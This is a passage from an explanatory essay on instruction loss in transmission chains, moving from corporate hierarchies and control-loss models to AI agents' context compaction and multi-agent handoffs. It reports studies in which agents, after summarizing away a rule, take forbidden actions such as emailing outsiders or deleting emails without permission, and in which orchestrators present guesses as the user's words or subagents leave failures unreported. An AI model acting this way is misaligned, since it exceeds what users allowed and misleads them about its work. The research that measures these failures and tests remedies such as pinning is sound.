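The decline is close to a steady 28% loss per hop, whereas Allport and Postman's rumor chains lost most of their details early and then leveled off. This could mean companies lose information differently from laboratory chains. But Nichols doesn't explain what messages the firm followed or how it worked out that 67% of one had arrived. The number could be the share of facts that vice-presidents recalled, the share of vice-presidents who understood the main point, or somebody's estimate, which might well decline this smoothly.

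Nichols blamed the losses on status, arguing that people become tense when they talk to a superior. His evidence was that two directors or two foremen talking to each other sometimes achieved 90%. However, he compared what peers sometimes achieved with what superiors and subordinates achieved on average, so the real gap may be smaller.

A better test is to send known messages down a real chain of command, as Keith Davis did with spoken messages in a manufacturing firm in 1968. Researchers still have to decide what counts as part of a message. Laing (1980), in *Communication and its constraints on the structure of organisations*, passed verbal information through a series of people to measure loss and distortion, and first had to develop a method for coding and classifying the information. We don't know how Savage-Lewis coded its messages, so it is safest not to treat its percentages as measurements.

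### Can managers name their company's priorities?

Later researchers asked managers what they knew instead of tracking a message. London Business School describes a survey in which Donald Sull and Rebecca Homkes asked 11,000 executives and managers from more than 400 companies to list their company's top three to five priorities. Only a third could list the top three, and even with five tries, only about half named the same single priority.

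Transmission can't be the whole explanation, because only about half of the senior managers directly involved in setting the company's objectives could identify them (Fortune, 2015).

*No One Knows Your Strategy*, an article by Sull and his colleagues in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a later survey that compared levels of management in 124 organizations. Each manager could list up to five priorities, and an algorithm and human coders compared the answers with the official list. Managers passed if they named three official priorities, even if the company had five. Only 28% of the executives and middle managers responsible for carrying out the strategy passed. In the typical company, 51% of the top team passed, compared with 22% of the executives who reported to them. The pass rate fell more gradually below that level.

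The survey counted people who passed a threshold, and that share can fall much faster than average knowledge, so the results don't show that more than half of the message disappeared between the top team and the next level. Suppose a company has five priorities and everyone at a given level has the same chance of knowing each one. For 51% of the top team to know at least three, that chance must be about 50%, and for 22% of the next level to do so, about 34%. The average manager then knows 2.5 priorities in the top team and 1.7 at the next level, a loss of about a third. Real knowledge is less evenly spread than this, so the calculation only shows how much the scoring can matter.

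One company in the survey, which the researchers call Generex, had kept the same five priorities for two years. Its CEO talked about them regularly, and 97% of its senior leaders said they clearly understood them. But when asked to list the priorities, only a quarter of the leaders could name three, and a third couldn't name any. Of the 11 members of the top team, six could name at least four, three could name one, and two got none right. Together, they also listed eight priorities that weren't official.

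Chief Executive's *The Illusion Of Alignment* describes a company where 84% of staff said they were clear about the five top priorities. The CEO discussed these at every management meeting, but fewer than a third of her direct reports could name even two. Self-reports are evidently a poor measure of whether people understood a message.

Still, a manager who can't recite the company's priorities may know exactly what their own team has to do. If a vice-president turned "expand in Asia" into "hire two Japanese-speaking engineers by June," direct reports who remembered only the second version would fail the survey, even though it may be the one they need. But they would find it harder to make a sensible decision if, for example, the company decided to expand in Korea instead.

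Many managers seem to hear only about their own team's goals. Half of the executives one level below the top team said their boss regularly connected their goals to the company's wider plans, while 37% said their boss talked only about the team's objectives and 12% said their boss struggled to explain why their priorities mattered. Of the survey's 69 questions, the best predictor of whether managers knew the strategy was whether bosses consistently explained priorities in terms of both the team and the company. The researchers recommend that bosses do this, which sounds sensible, but the survey doesn't show that it works, because companies with a clear strategy may find it easier to explain.

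### Unheard, forgotten or changed

A worker who can't repeat an order may never have heard it. Fortune (2013) reported a consultancy's poll in which 83% of field workers were not on company email and 73% relied on their supervisors. If a supervisor forgets to pass on an order, workers like these may have no other way to learn about it.

Others hear the message and forget it, or never take it in. The CEO's direct reports had presumably attended the meetings where she discussed her five priorities, so most had probably heard them all. The survey asked them to list the priorities from memory, which is harder than recognizing them. If they could have picked the official priorities out of a longer list, the trouble was recall, but if they had confidently picked the wrong ones, they may have learned a different list from somebody.

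People can also receive every word and not understand it. Opinion Research Corporation found, according to Time, that only 12% of workers fully understood the average article in a company magazine. The researchers suggested replacing "company revenues" with "company earnings" and "excise tax" with "sales tax". Neither substitute means quite the same as the original, so some of the advice would have made the articles easier to read but less accurate.

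Finally, a manager may change the message on purpose. *Communication Barriers to Effective Manufacturing* describes how specialist groups within manufacturing firms grew apart and their managers began to edit orders and interpret them selectively. This didn't seriously interfere with communication up and down within a group, but different groups ended up describing the same product in very different ways. Although this was observed rather than measured, it suggests why deliberate changes can be hard to notice, since people who all hear the same edited order from their manager will agree about what it was.

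There is more evidence of people withholding information from their superiors. Nichols thought that employees learn early not to carry bad news upward. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, examined about 10,000 assessments of ideas and found that middle managers passed less information upward in steeper hierarchies. A manager who doesn't pass on an idea may still remember it, so a better memory or a clearer memo wouldn't help.

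These causes matter when using the survey results to predict what happens to an instruction. If workers haven't heard the instruction, sending it again by another route should help, but if their manager has changed it, the resent instruction will contradict the manager's version and they will have to decide whom to obey.

### Control loss

In the 1960s, economists used the loss of instructions to explain why large organizations are hard to run. Gordon Tullock wrote about the problem in 1965, and Anthony Downs proposed a "Law of Diminishing Control", which holds that the larger an organization becomes, the less control the people at the top have over what it does. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, turned the idea into a formula:

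control = *a*ⁿ⁻¹

Here *n* is the number of levels, including the workers, and *a* is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. The exponent is *n* − 1 because six levels have five steps between them. If *a* is 0.9, a company with six levels carries out 0.9⁵, or 59%, of what its top manager intends. To match the 20% that Nichols reported, *a* would have to be about 0.72.

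Williamson wanted to know how large a company should grow. If every manager has ten subordinates, adding a level makes the company and its wage bill about ten times larger. Useful output grows only ninefold, because a tenth of what remained of the top manager's intentions is lost. A company that earned $2 for every $1 of wages, after paying for materials, would earn $1.80 after adding one level and $1.06 after six. After seven, it would earn $0.96 and lose money. A company with a higher *a* could grow larger before losing money, but any value below 1 eventually limits its size.

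Giving each manager fewer subordinates doesn't necessarily help. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, point out that a company with 100 workers needs three levels if each manager can handle ten people, and four if each can handle only five. Managers with smaller teams can spend more time with each person, but every instruction has to pass through an extra level. If *a* is 0.85 with the larger teams, it would have to rise to about 0.9 with the smaller ones to make up for that level.

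Control loss also includes detail lost as reports travel up. As a company grows, its top manager has to learn about more activities, so the reports on each one become less detailed, and so do the instructions the manager sends back down. Williamson therefore expected some loss of control even if everyone wanted the same thing, and more if they didn't. Kenneth Boulding, another economist, had said in a lecture that the heads of large authoritarian organizations were likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

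### What Williamson took from Bartlett

Williamson relied on Bartlett's serial reproduction experiments to justify the idea that instructions degrade at each level. He quoted Bartlett's conclusion that names and numbers rarely survive more than a few reproductions, and that even opinions can end up reversed. He also described a drawing of an owl that became a recognizable cat after 18 people had redrawn it, each from the previous person's version.

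Williamson described the experiments as oral transmission, but Bartlett's participants read and wrote alone. This weakens the comparison with a company, because a foreman can usually ask the plant manager what a memo means or reread it, and the participants could do neither with their texts.

A larger problem is that the experiments don't support the formula's assumption that *a* is constant. Bartlett didn't estimate a rate of loss, and later chains such as Allport and Postman's often lost much more at the first retelling than at later ones. If the same is true of instructions, a company's sixth level would lose far less than its second, and Williamson's limit on size would be much weaker.

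The experiments also measured what people reproduced, while *a* measures what they carry out. A worker may remember an order word for word and ignore it, or forget it and still do what the manager wanted because the job normally requires it.

The comparison holds up better on confidence. In the passage Williamson quoted, Bartlett noted that participants could be very satisfied with their efforts and believe they had omitted only unessential matters. The senior leaders at Generex were just as confident, although their survey tested whether they knew the strategy, not whether they had passed it on.

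### Losses that a later level can repair

Williamson assumed that losses add up from level to level and that nothing systematically makes up for them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend this assumption by arguing that if a boss misunderstands 10% of the instructions from above, it would be odd to suppose that the workers will ever receive that 10% correctly. Their argument nearly always holds in a chain where each person hears only from the one above.

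But in a real company, the board can also put an order in writing and have every manager forward it unchanged. If a worker understands 90% of what they read, they will understand 90% of a forwarded order whether it passed through one level or five. If each of five levels instead restated the order and kept 90% of it, only 59% would remain. Downs called messages that can pass through an organization without alteration "distortion-proof".

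Writing an order down keeps its wording intact, but Nichols complained that businesses now had too much paper. He had heard that a company in Terre Haute, Indiana, nearly went bankrupt when someone misunderstood a spoken instruction and production broke down. The company adopted the slogan "Never Say it—Write it", and other firms copied it. An office manager at Emerson Electric had counted 5,000 different memo forms there, 120 of which nobody had ever used. Nichols himself received 15 to 20 large envelopes a week, many of them containing long reports marked "For your information", and he piled them on his desk until they fell over.

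Senior managers can also skip levels and talk directly to workers, but a director who doesn't know what the workers do may give them an instruction they can't use. *No One Knows Your Strategy* is skeptical of more town hall meetings and company-wide emails. The researchers found the steepest drop in understanding just below the top team, so they advise executives to make sure their direct reports understand the strategy before trying to reach everybody else.

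Monitoring lets managers notice and correct mistakes, but economists have disagreed about how much it can achieve. In 1980, Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller developed a model in which effective monitoring allows a company to grow without limit and without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject it, arguing that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than its original. That is true, but a copy can easily be more faithful than the *previous copy* if the person checking it has seen the original. A vice-president who visits a factory and finds workers following a garbled order can tell them what the board actually said. A foreman who heard only the garbled version would enforce that version.

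Some orders are also easier to check than others. Anyone can count the chairs a factory makes, so a manager who changed an order for 500 chairs to 400 would probably have to explain the difference. It is much harder to check whether workers are treating customers "with reasonable flexibility", and each level can give the phrase a slightly different meaning without anyone noticing.

Repeating a message should help too, if the losses are independent. If two separate chains each deliver 59% of an order's details, a worker should receive 83% of them from at least one. But if both chains tend to lose the same details, the second adds very little.

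The CEOs' experience suggests that when a message doesn't get through the first time, repeating it often fails too. The CEO in *The Illusion Of Alignment* raised her priorities at every meeting, yet most of her direct reports still couldn't name two. If each monthly meeting had given a manager an independent one-in-five chance of learning a priority for good, 93% of managers would have known it after a year. Whatever kept her reports from taking in the priorities at one meeting, such as thinking the list had little to do with their own work, probably stopped them at the next one too.

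The number of levels can affect how much each one loses. Williamson's formula keeps *a* the same when a company adds a level, but Reitzig and Maciejovsky's finding suggests that managers in taller hierarchies pass less information upward. If that also applies to instructions coming down, a new level would cause more loss than the formula predicts, because the existing levels would also lose more.

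## What happens to rules when an AI agent summarizes its own history

An AI agent can lose an instruction without any layers of management, because context compaction turns even a single agent into a chain.

### How compaction works

An agent's history begins with a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and a list of tools. Every user message, response and tool result is added to it, and the software sends the whole history to the model at each step. When the history reaches a set size, often 90% to 95% of the context window, the software asks the model to summarize it, and the agent continues from the summary until the history reaches that size again. After five summaries, a rule from the user's first message has passed through a transmission chain of five links, usually with the same model at every link.

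The software could avoid this by summarizing the full history each time, since many agents keep a complete record in storage. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains that this would be slow and expensive. With Claude Fable 5, turning 800,000 tokens of history (a token is a word or part of one) into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Popular coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI therefore build each summary on the last one. Codex warns users that multiple compactions can make the model less accurate.

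New material arrives at every hop, but the summary hardly gets longer. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, gave four open-weight models histories of between 2,000 and 98,000 tokens. The longest histories were 48 times as long as the shortest, but their summaries were only about three times as long. Asking for a "very detailed" summary made little difference. Cim and colleagues suggest that models learn in training how long a summary should be, which would make that length an attractor. A rule then shares roughly the same space with more and more material.

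### Rules in long programming tasks

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked rules through many rounds of compaction. In one of their benchmarks, ProgramBench, an agent gets a program it can run but not read and has to write its own version. The first message gives three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. After each compaction, another model checked which rules the summary still stated.

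On average, the first summary was missing 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth was missing 1.9, even though the prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist. If every summary had lost the same share of the remaining rules as the first, fewer than 0.1 rules would have been left after ten summaries, instead of about one. The losses therefore came mostly at the start, as in the rumor chains.

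The number of rules missing from summaries varied widely by model, averaging 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.8 for GPT-5.4, and 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. The two GPT models also summarized their history far more often, so the averages for later summaries mostly reflect those two models. Some of the apparent loss of rules between the first summary and the tenth may therefore be due to the changing mix of models.

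The agents' scores barely showed any of this. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, did about equally well whether the software compacted their history at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. But GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored only 0.38 with early compaction, instead of about 0.60, on a benchmark about replicating research papers.

Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can re-ground itself by rereading its own files to find out what it has built. It can't recover the rules this way because they exist only in the conversation, and a benchmark that scores only the finished program won't detect their loss.

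Compaction does hurt performance when the limit is much tighter. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested MiniMax-M3 with limits of 16,000 tokens or less. The model completed fewer tasks and was less consistent, especially on long tasks, even though it could look up the lost information again.

### Which of a user's instructions survive

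Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions that still applied at the time of compaction. The next summary kept about 81% of them, or 75% according to a stricter judge.

| Kind of instruction | Example | Share lost in one summary |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6% |
| How to work | Pause for review between phases | 36% |
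| What not to do | Leave a certain file alone | 37% |

The model probably writes down what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without knowing that it should have paused for review. Some instructions are also less visible in the work than others. A description of a half-finished program will naturally mention its features, but nothing in an unchanged file shows that the agent was told to leave it alone.

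### Why another test found 17%

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They inserted constraints, such as an order to draft emails but never send them, into the first user message of histories of 100,000 tokens or more, and only 17% of the constraints survived compaction. Their test suite is now called CONPACT, but other papers cite it under an earlier name, COMPINT.

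The 17% is an average over eight compaction methods. Two don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. Four used open-weight models and kept about 9%. The other two used GPT-5.4-mini with different prompts and kept about half, ranging from 6.7% to 98% depending on the prompt and the kind of history. Summaries of 100,000-token histories were also very short, with an average compression of 182 to 1.

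Differences in the kinds of instruction explain little of the gap, since even the worst-preserved kinds in the real coding sessions survived more than 60% of the time. The artificial placement can't explain all of it either, because Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them, though they didn't try GPT-5.4-mini on these. Weaker models and very short summaries probably account for most of the difference. For someone using a current coding tool, 81% is the better estimate, but it covers only one hop.

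### When a missing rule changes what the agent does

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents break the rules that their summaries omit. Each session states a rule, continues with harmless tasks, and ends with a request for something the rule forbids. For instance, a company bans emails to outsiders, and the user later asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's final action.

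The experiment had 1,323 episodes with seven models, and 189 of those episodes tested ordinary compaction. No model broke a rule that was still in its uncompacted history. After compaction, the violation rate was 30%, compared with 47% when the agent had never received the rule.

For five of the models, Chen also had a judge check whether the rule was still in the compacted text. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 cases where it was still there, but broke it in 38% of the 315 cases where it was missing. Summaries that lose a rule may be worse in other ways too, so Chen took one model, GLM-5.1, and varied only whether its summaries included the rule. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when the summary included it. It also obeyed the rule in a long, uncompacted history, so length alone wasn't the cause.

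Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with an email agent. They asked it to suggest messages to delete and told it, "Don't act until I tell you to." It deleted nothing before compaction, but afterward it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary had lost the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 in which the instruction survived.

The link was much weaker in ProgramBench. Between one summary and the next, agents broke 0.6% of the rules missing from the earlier summary and 0.3% of the rules still in it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before the first compaction. The link was probably stronger in Chen's sessions partly because they always end with a request for the forbidden action, while a programming agent may have no reason to go online. The 30% figure is therefore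 a poor estimate of how often agents break rules in ordinary use, but it shows what can happen when a user asks for something a forgotten rule would have prevented.

### Shorter summaries and different summarizers

Shorter summaries preserved fewer rules. When Chen cut the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A 15-word summary has little room for rules, but even the 300-word summaries left out 12% of them. In a separate test, summarizing repeatedly also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

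Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the share of 15 attempts in which the acting model broke a company rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent. The summarizer's influence is well supported, because every agent did well with GLM's summaries, while GLM did badly with the other models' summaries. But Chen goes too far in ruling out the agent, since DeepSeek broke the rules almost three times as often as Claude when both used DeepSeek's summaries. Still, a company that uses a cheaper model to write summaries should test that model as well as the one that does the work.

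### Company rules and norms the model already holds

Five of Chen's nine rules were arbitrary company policies, such as writing emails only in English or buying nothing that costs more than $100. The other four were norms that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised the violation rate from 0% to 50% for the company policies and from 0% to 6% for the norms.

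These figures measure what the agents did, not what the summaries contained, so they don't show that the norms survive summarizing better. Suppose that summaries drop each kind of rule 60% of the time, and that without the rule, the model would send the forbidden email 80% of the time but disclose the social security number only 10% of the time. Violations would then be 48% for the company rule and 6% for the norm, close to the real results, although both rules survived equally often.

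When a summary omits a norm, the model's own dispositions supply it, much as the listener's prior supplied "pear" in the farmers' market example. A model might even be more likely to omit a norm because it seems too obvious to mention. Testing this would require counting how often each kind of rule appears in the summaries.

A company that tests its agent only with requests for social security numbers may find no violations, even if the agent's summaries have lost every rule it was given. The company's own policies are more at risk because nothing except the stated rules leads the model to follow them.

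### Pinning

The simplest remedy is pinning, in which the software stores the rules separately and inserts an exact copy after every summary, so the rules never pass through the chain. In Chen's experiment, pinning brought violations back to 0% for all seven models. It added about 47 tokens after each compaction, which is less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. It also didn't make agents too cautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests with pinning, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the uncompacted history.

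Rules in the system prompt get the same protection if the software never summarizes that part. When Chen put company rules there, compaction did not increase violations, but it increased them by 50 percentage points when the same rules were in a user message. Users often give instructions halfway through a job, though, and a person or program has to recognize those as rules before the software can pin them.

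Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message, look for instructions that should last, and add them to a list that the software attached to every summary. The list preserved 90% to 95% of the constraints. Telling the summarizing model to preserve constraints was much less effective. In the histories made of ordinary chats, where survival was lowest, this instruction raised the survival rate from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another.

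The list isn't an exact copy, because the small model rewrites each instruction as a single sentence. Each rule is therefore rewritten once instead of at every summary, but a mistake in that rewrite stays on the list. Wang and colleagues also don't describe a step for removing a rule that the user later withdraws.

Pinning works only for rules that someone has stated. A user who has rejected three reports for being too long has made a preference fairly clear, but there may be no sentence to copy. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, it has to pass on the pinned rules too.

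A pinned rule can also conflict with a summary that has changed the task. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to the email agent right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session they describe, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam.

Agents may follow the summary even when they can still see the original request. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, used a setup in which the software never summarized the user's task. One user asked the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary listed sending "the comma-separated movie list" as the next step, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Rewritten instructions like this led to 15 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analyzed.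 Similarly, in Jagiello and Hills' experiment, people who received the original documents again still passed on the previous person's slant.

Summaries can distort an agent's history, and copying more of it unchanged may help. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a coding session in which the summary turned an open question into a firm "no". The agent later treated that answer as its own finding and gave up a plan that would have worked. Their alternative keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible writing word for word, but removes tool results and hidden reasoning. With this method, the agent stuck to its plan in 24 of 35 runs, compared with 13 of 35 with ordinary summaries and all 15 runs when the history was not compacted.

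This was a single case, and most of the runs used one fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B. But with GPT-6.1 Terra, a version of the method kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs, while ordinary summaries never kept it. The word-for-word record keeps growing, though, so in a long enough session the software will have to shorten that too.

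## How well AI agents hand tasks to one another

An agent working from its own summary has a summary of everything, but a subagent usually starts with only what another agent has chosen to give it. In the proof-writing system described in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), subagents can't see the orchestrator's conversation, so they act only on the instructions, notes and files they receive. Chains of subagents may not be long. In Claude Code, a subagent can start other subagents, but only three layers deep, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

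### Copying a brief six times

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) measured how well models pass on a complete brief when they have no other task. Each brief covered a software migration, an incident or a delivery. A program wrote it from twelve facts, such as who owned a task, how many days remained and which actions were forbidden. At each of six hops, a model received only the previous message and had to reissue the whole brief. A strong model then answered twelve questions using only the new message, and a program checked its answers against the original facts.

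Zeng compared five formats:

- ordinary prose
- prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes exactly
- JSON, a common data format, with six fixed headings such as "people" and "prohibitions"
- triples, which are lines giving a subject, a relation and an object
- key-value lines, each with a label and a value

With DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3% of the answers were still correct after six hops in every format. Prose with the instruction to convey every fact scored 100%, and its messages were about a quarter shorter than those in JSON, which scored 99.8%. The small losses came mostly at the first hop, when the model converted the brief to a new format, and only ordinary prose kept getting slightly worse after that. Zeng also asked the model to explain at every hop what was most urgent in the brief. This made the messages 24% to 53% longer but hardly affected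 their accuracy.

Qwen2.5 1.5B, a model small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card, did much worse. Its chains ended between 61% and 82%, depending on the format.

| Format | Correct after one hop | Correct after six hops |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, told to convey every fact | 96% | 82% |
| Triples | 82% | 61% |
| JSON | 80% | 75% |
| Key-value lines | 77% | 62% |

Ordinary prose lost about 22 percentage points between the first hop and the sixth, the most of any format.

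The small model had trouble turning a brief into JSON, and a fifth of the answers were wrong after the first hop. Once the facts were in JSON, it lost only five more points. With the instructed prose, it kept nearly everything at first, then lost about three points per hop. At those rates, JSON would overtake the instructed prose at the ninth or tenth hop, which a three-layer delegation chain would not reach. Zeng warns that this estimate extrapolates beyond the data.

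Zeng suggests that JSON held up because its fixed headings gave every fact a definite place, but the model may also have seen a lot of JSON in training. Triples got worse almost as fast as ordinary prose, so structure alone didn't prevent drift.

In another test with the small model, Zeng replaced a task owner's name with a wrong one after the third hop. Three hops later, 83% to 100% of the chains still had the wrong name, depending on the format. The right name survived about as often in matching chains without the planted error. The error did not noticeably affect the other facts. The model did not correct the name in any format, and could not have, because nothing else in the message implied who the owner was. A more informative test would plant an error that contradicts another fact, such as a deadline after the launch, because a careful model could detect it.

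### Why some chains collapse

Zeng contrasts these results with those of Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), who reported in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* that the accuracy of a chain of five agents fell from 90.7% to 22.5%. These figures are from the paper's first version, from March. The October version is mostly about a different problem, in which a coordinator can go back to the original records.

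In the March experiment, GPT-4.1 mini answered 200 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Accuracy was 90.7% when a single agent saw the question and answered it. In the chains, the first agent was told to write two or three paragraphs analyzing the question without answering it. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's message, and the last one had to choose A, B, C or D. Accuracy was 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

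This is quite different from copying a brief, because the first agent wasn't told to pass on the question or the four options. The last agent may often have had to choose a letter without knowing what the letters stood for, which would explain why most of the fall had already happened with two agents. When the first agent in the three-agent chain instead passed on only its probability for each option, accuracy on 50 of the questions rose from 58.1% to 75.2%.

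Zeng attributes the collapse of chains to stages that transform the content or to weak models. This fits Ao and colleagues' chains, in which the first stage turned a question into an essay about it. It also fits two results with fairly strong models that had to do more than copy. Gemini 3.0 Flash lost two thirds of the details in the library article when prompted for the important parts, and even the best models in Laban and colleagues' tests damaged documents that they had to split up and reassemble.

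But "transforming" is too broad a category to predict much. Four probabilities resemble the original question even less than an essay does, yet they worked better because they contained what the last agent needed. Zeng also never gave the strong model a transforming task, so the explanation depends on comparing experiments that used different models and materials. A direct test would give one model the same briefs and vary only the instruction, telling it either to reissue everything or to divide the work.

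Orchestrators do have to divide the work, so Zeng's 97.3% is probably closer to the best delegation can achieve than to a typical result.

A handoff can also include every fact and still mislead the next agent. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer finds that a document can't go out because it lacks security approval. The handoff mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that can wait until the document has been sent. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

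Sun and colleagues tested several ways of rewriting a requirement in a handoff between agents. When the handoff described the requirement as somebody else's responsibility, 77% of requirements lost their force, and the next agent chose a forbidden action 61% of the time. After several rounds of compression, 97% lost their force, but the next agent chose a forbidden action only 32% of the time. Counting only forbidden actions would therefore make the compressed handoffs look better. When the handoff stated the requirement directly, agents never chose a forbidden action. The researchers chose how to rewrite the handoffs, so these rates don't measure how often agents weaken requirements on their own.

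### Details the user never gave

Orchestrators also add things. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, asked four models for simple facts, such as the release years of five titles. In one setup, a single agent searched the web. In another, an orchestrator that couldn't search had to send each title to a subagent that could. All five were book titles, but the request didn't mention this.

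GPT-5 usually added the missing medium, such as "novel", to its queries. When it had to delegate questions about older books, it did so in 98% of queries, and 93% of these additions were correct. For books newer than its training data, only 4% to 6% of the additions were correct, depending on whether delegation was optional or required.

One of the new books was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 asked its subagent when the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron came out. The subagent answered 2015, which is correct for the song.

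This error is assimilation, because the orchestrator fitted an unfamiliar title to something it already knew, just as Allport and Postman's volunteers turned explosives in a Red Cross truck into medical supplies. The title and the request for a year both arrived intact, so the query would have received full marks on a score that counted surviving details. Losing details would have done less harm, since a subagent that received only the title might well have found the book.

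The same habit helps when the orchestrator's expectations are right. For the 2016 novel *Sebring*, an orchestrator added the author's name, Kristen Ashley, which helped the subagent find the right book. An instruction never to assume anything could therefore make some searches worse. A newer model would recognize newer books, but the same problem could arise with anything published after its own training cutoff.

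GPT-5 stated its guess as if the user had said it, and the subagent couldn't tell it was a guess. GPT-5 arguably had to interpret the request somehow, and a person who saw only the title might also have thought of the song, but it could have written "probably the song" or left the title for the subagent to look up. In another case, GPT-5 asked about a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is a 2026 novel. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent still guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave that as its final answer. Single agents also added details to their searches, though less often, and they still had the user's request in their context when the results came back.

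Averaged over four models and four kinds of question, single agents correctly answered 77% of questions about older facts and 75% of questions about newer facts. When delegation was required, accuracy was still 77% for older facts but only 66% for newer ones.

Information was also lost when subagents reported back to the orchestrator, so added details don't account for the whole gap. When GPT-5 had to delegate questions about economic growth in 2025, its accuracy was 35%, compared with 89% when it searched for itself. Subagents sometimes failed to open a web page and didn't report this, so the orchestrator sent more requests that ran into the same problem. Telling subagents to report such failures raised GPT-5's accuracy to 44%, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 73% to 64%.

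### Passing on judgments instead of evidence

Some agents have to pass on an assessment of what they received. In Fernandez (2026), *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, a Collector wrote a neutral report on a political claim, an Evaluator assessed the report, and a Decider chose a verdict after reading only the assessment. The 50 claims included 10 for each of five ratings, from "pants-fire" to "mostly-true". With GPT-4.1 mini, 90% of the verdicts were "half-true" or "barely-true", and none was "mostly-true". A run with 500 claims gave much the same result.

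To find out where the distinctions disappeared, Fernandez measured how far apart in meaning the five groups of claims were at each stage. The Collector's reports were as far apart as the original claims, but the Evaluator's assessments were 10.3% closer together. This figure was 41.7% in an earlier version of the paper because some of the prompts were in Italian while the claims were in English.

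A 10% change seems too small to explain why nine in ten verdicts fell into two categories. The Evaluator's instruction to look for problems may have mattered more. When Fernandez told it to look for reasons to believe the claims, the groups ended up further apart than they started, and the verdicts shifted toward "mostly-true" and "true". Such an Evaluator might keep the claims distinct and still push all the verdicts in one direction.

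An accurate judgment can leave out what the next agent needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes two agents, one that knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and one that knows which type arrived. If both types are equally common, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that the order and delivery match, and combining the two reports still gives 50%. If the agents name the connectors instead, they can tell whether the two match. In a larger version of this task, combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the facts gave it in all 60.

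Probabilities were enough in another of Chu and Shen's tasks, where each agent had an independent sensor reading about the same machine. They also helped in Ao and colleagues' chains, probably because the first agent had seen the whole question and could work out the answer alone. Judgments seem safe to pass on when each agent can make its own without the others' evidence. An agent may find it hard to know in advance whether this is true if it can't see what the others have.

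It can help to let the receiving agent ask for the information it needs. In a third task, one agent had a table of repair decisions for up to 64 error codes, and another knew which code had come up. With a limit of 64 tokens, sending as much of the table as would fit led to the right answer in 74 of 100 cases, while asking for the relevant entry worked every time. Asking no longer had an advantage when the researchers compressed the table enough to send all of it.

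### Notes from agents that are still learning

All of these agents had facts that they could have stated in full. Liu's agents had to work out the rules of an unfamiliar world by trying things, and each got only one attempt before leaving a note of up to 300 characters for the next. In one world, which had dials, buttons and lamps, an agent had to discover what the lamps meant. Liu compared chains of eight agents with a single agent that made eight attempts and remembered them all.

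For four of the six models, the eighth agent in a chain did about as well as the single agent did on its fourth attempt. For the other two, it matched the single agent's second or third attempt. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the later agents in the chains reached the goal 57% of the time, compared with 74% for the single agent in its later attempts.

The notes improved along the chain, which is unusual for a transmission chain and was possible because every agent observed the world directly. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes had 30% of the rules right after the first attempt and 50% by the fifth, but then stopped improving. A correct rule stayed correct in the next note 89% of the time, while a missing rule appeared there only 14% of the time. The next note repeated a wrong rule 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time, so errors were less persistent than Zeng's planted name, which the agents could not check.

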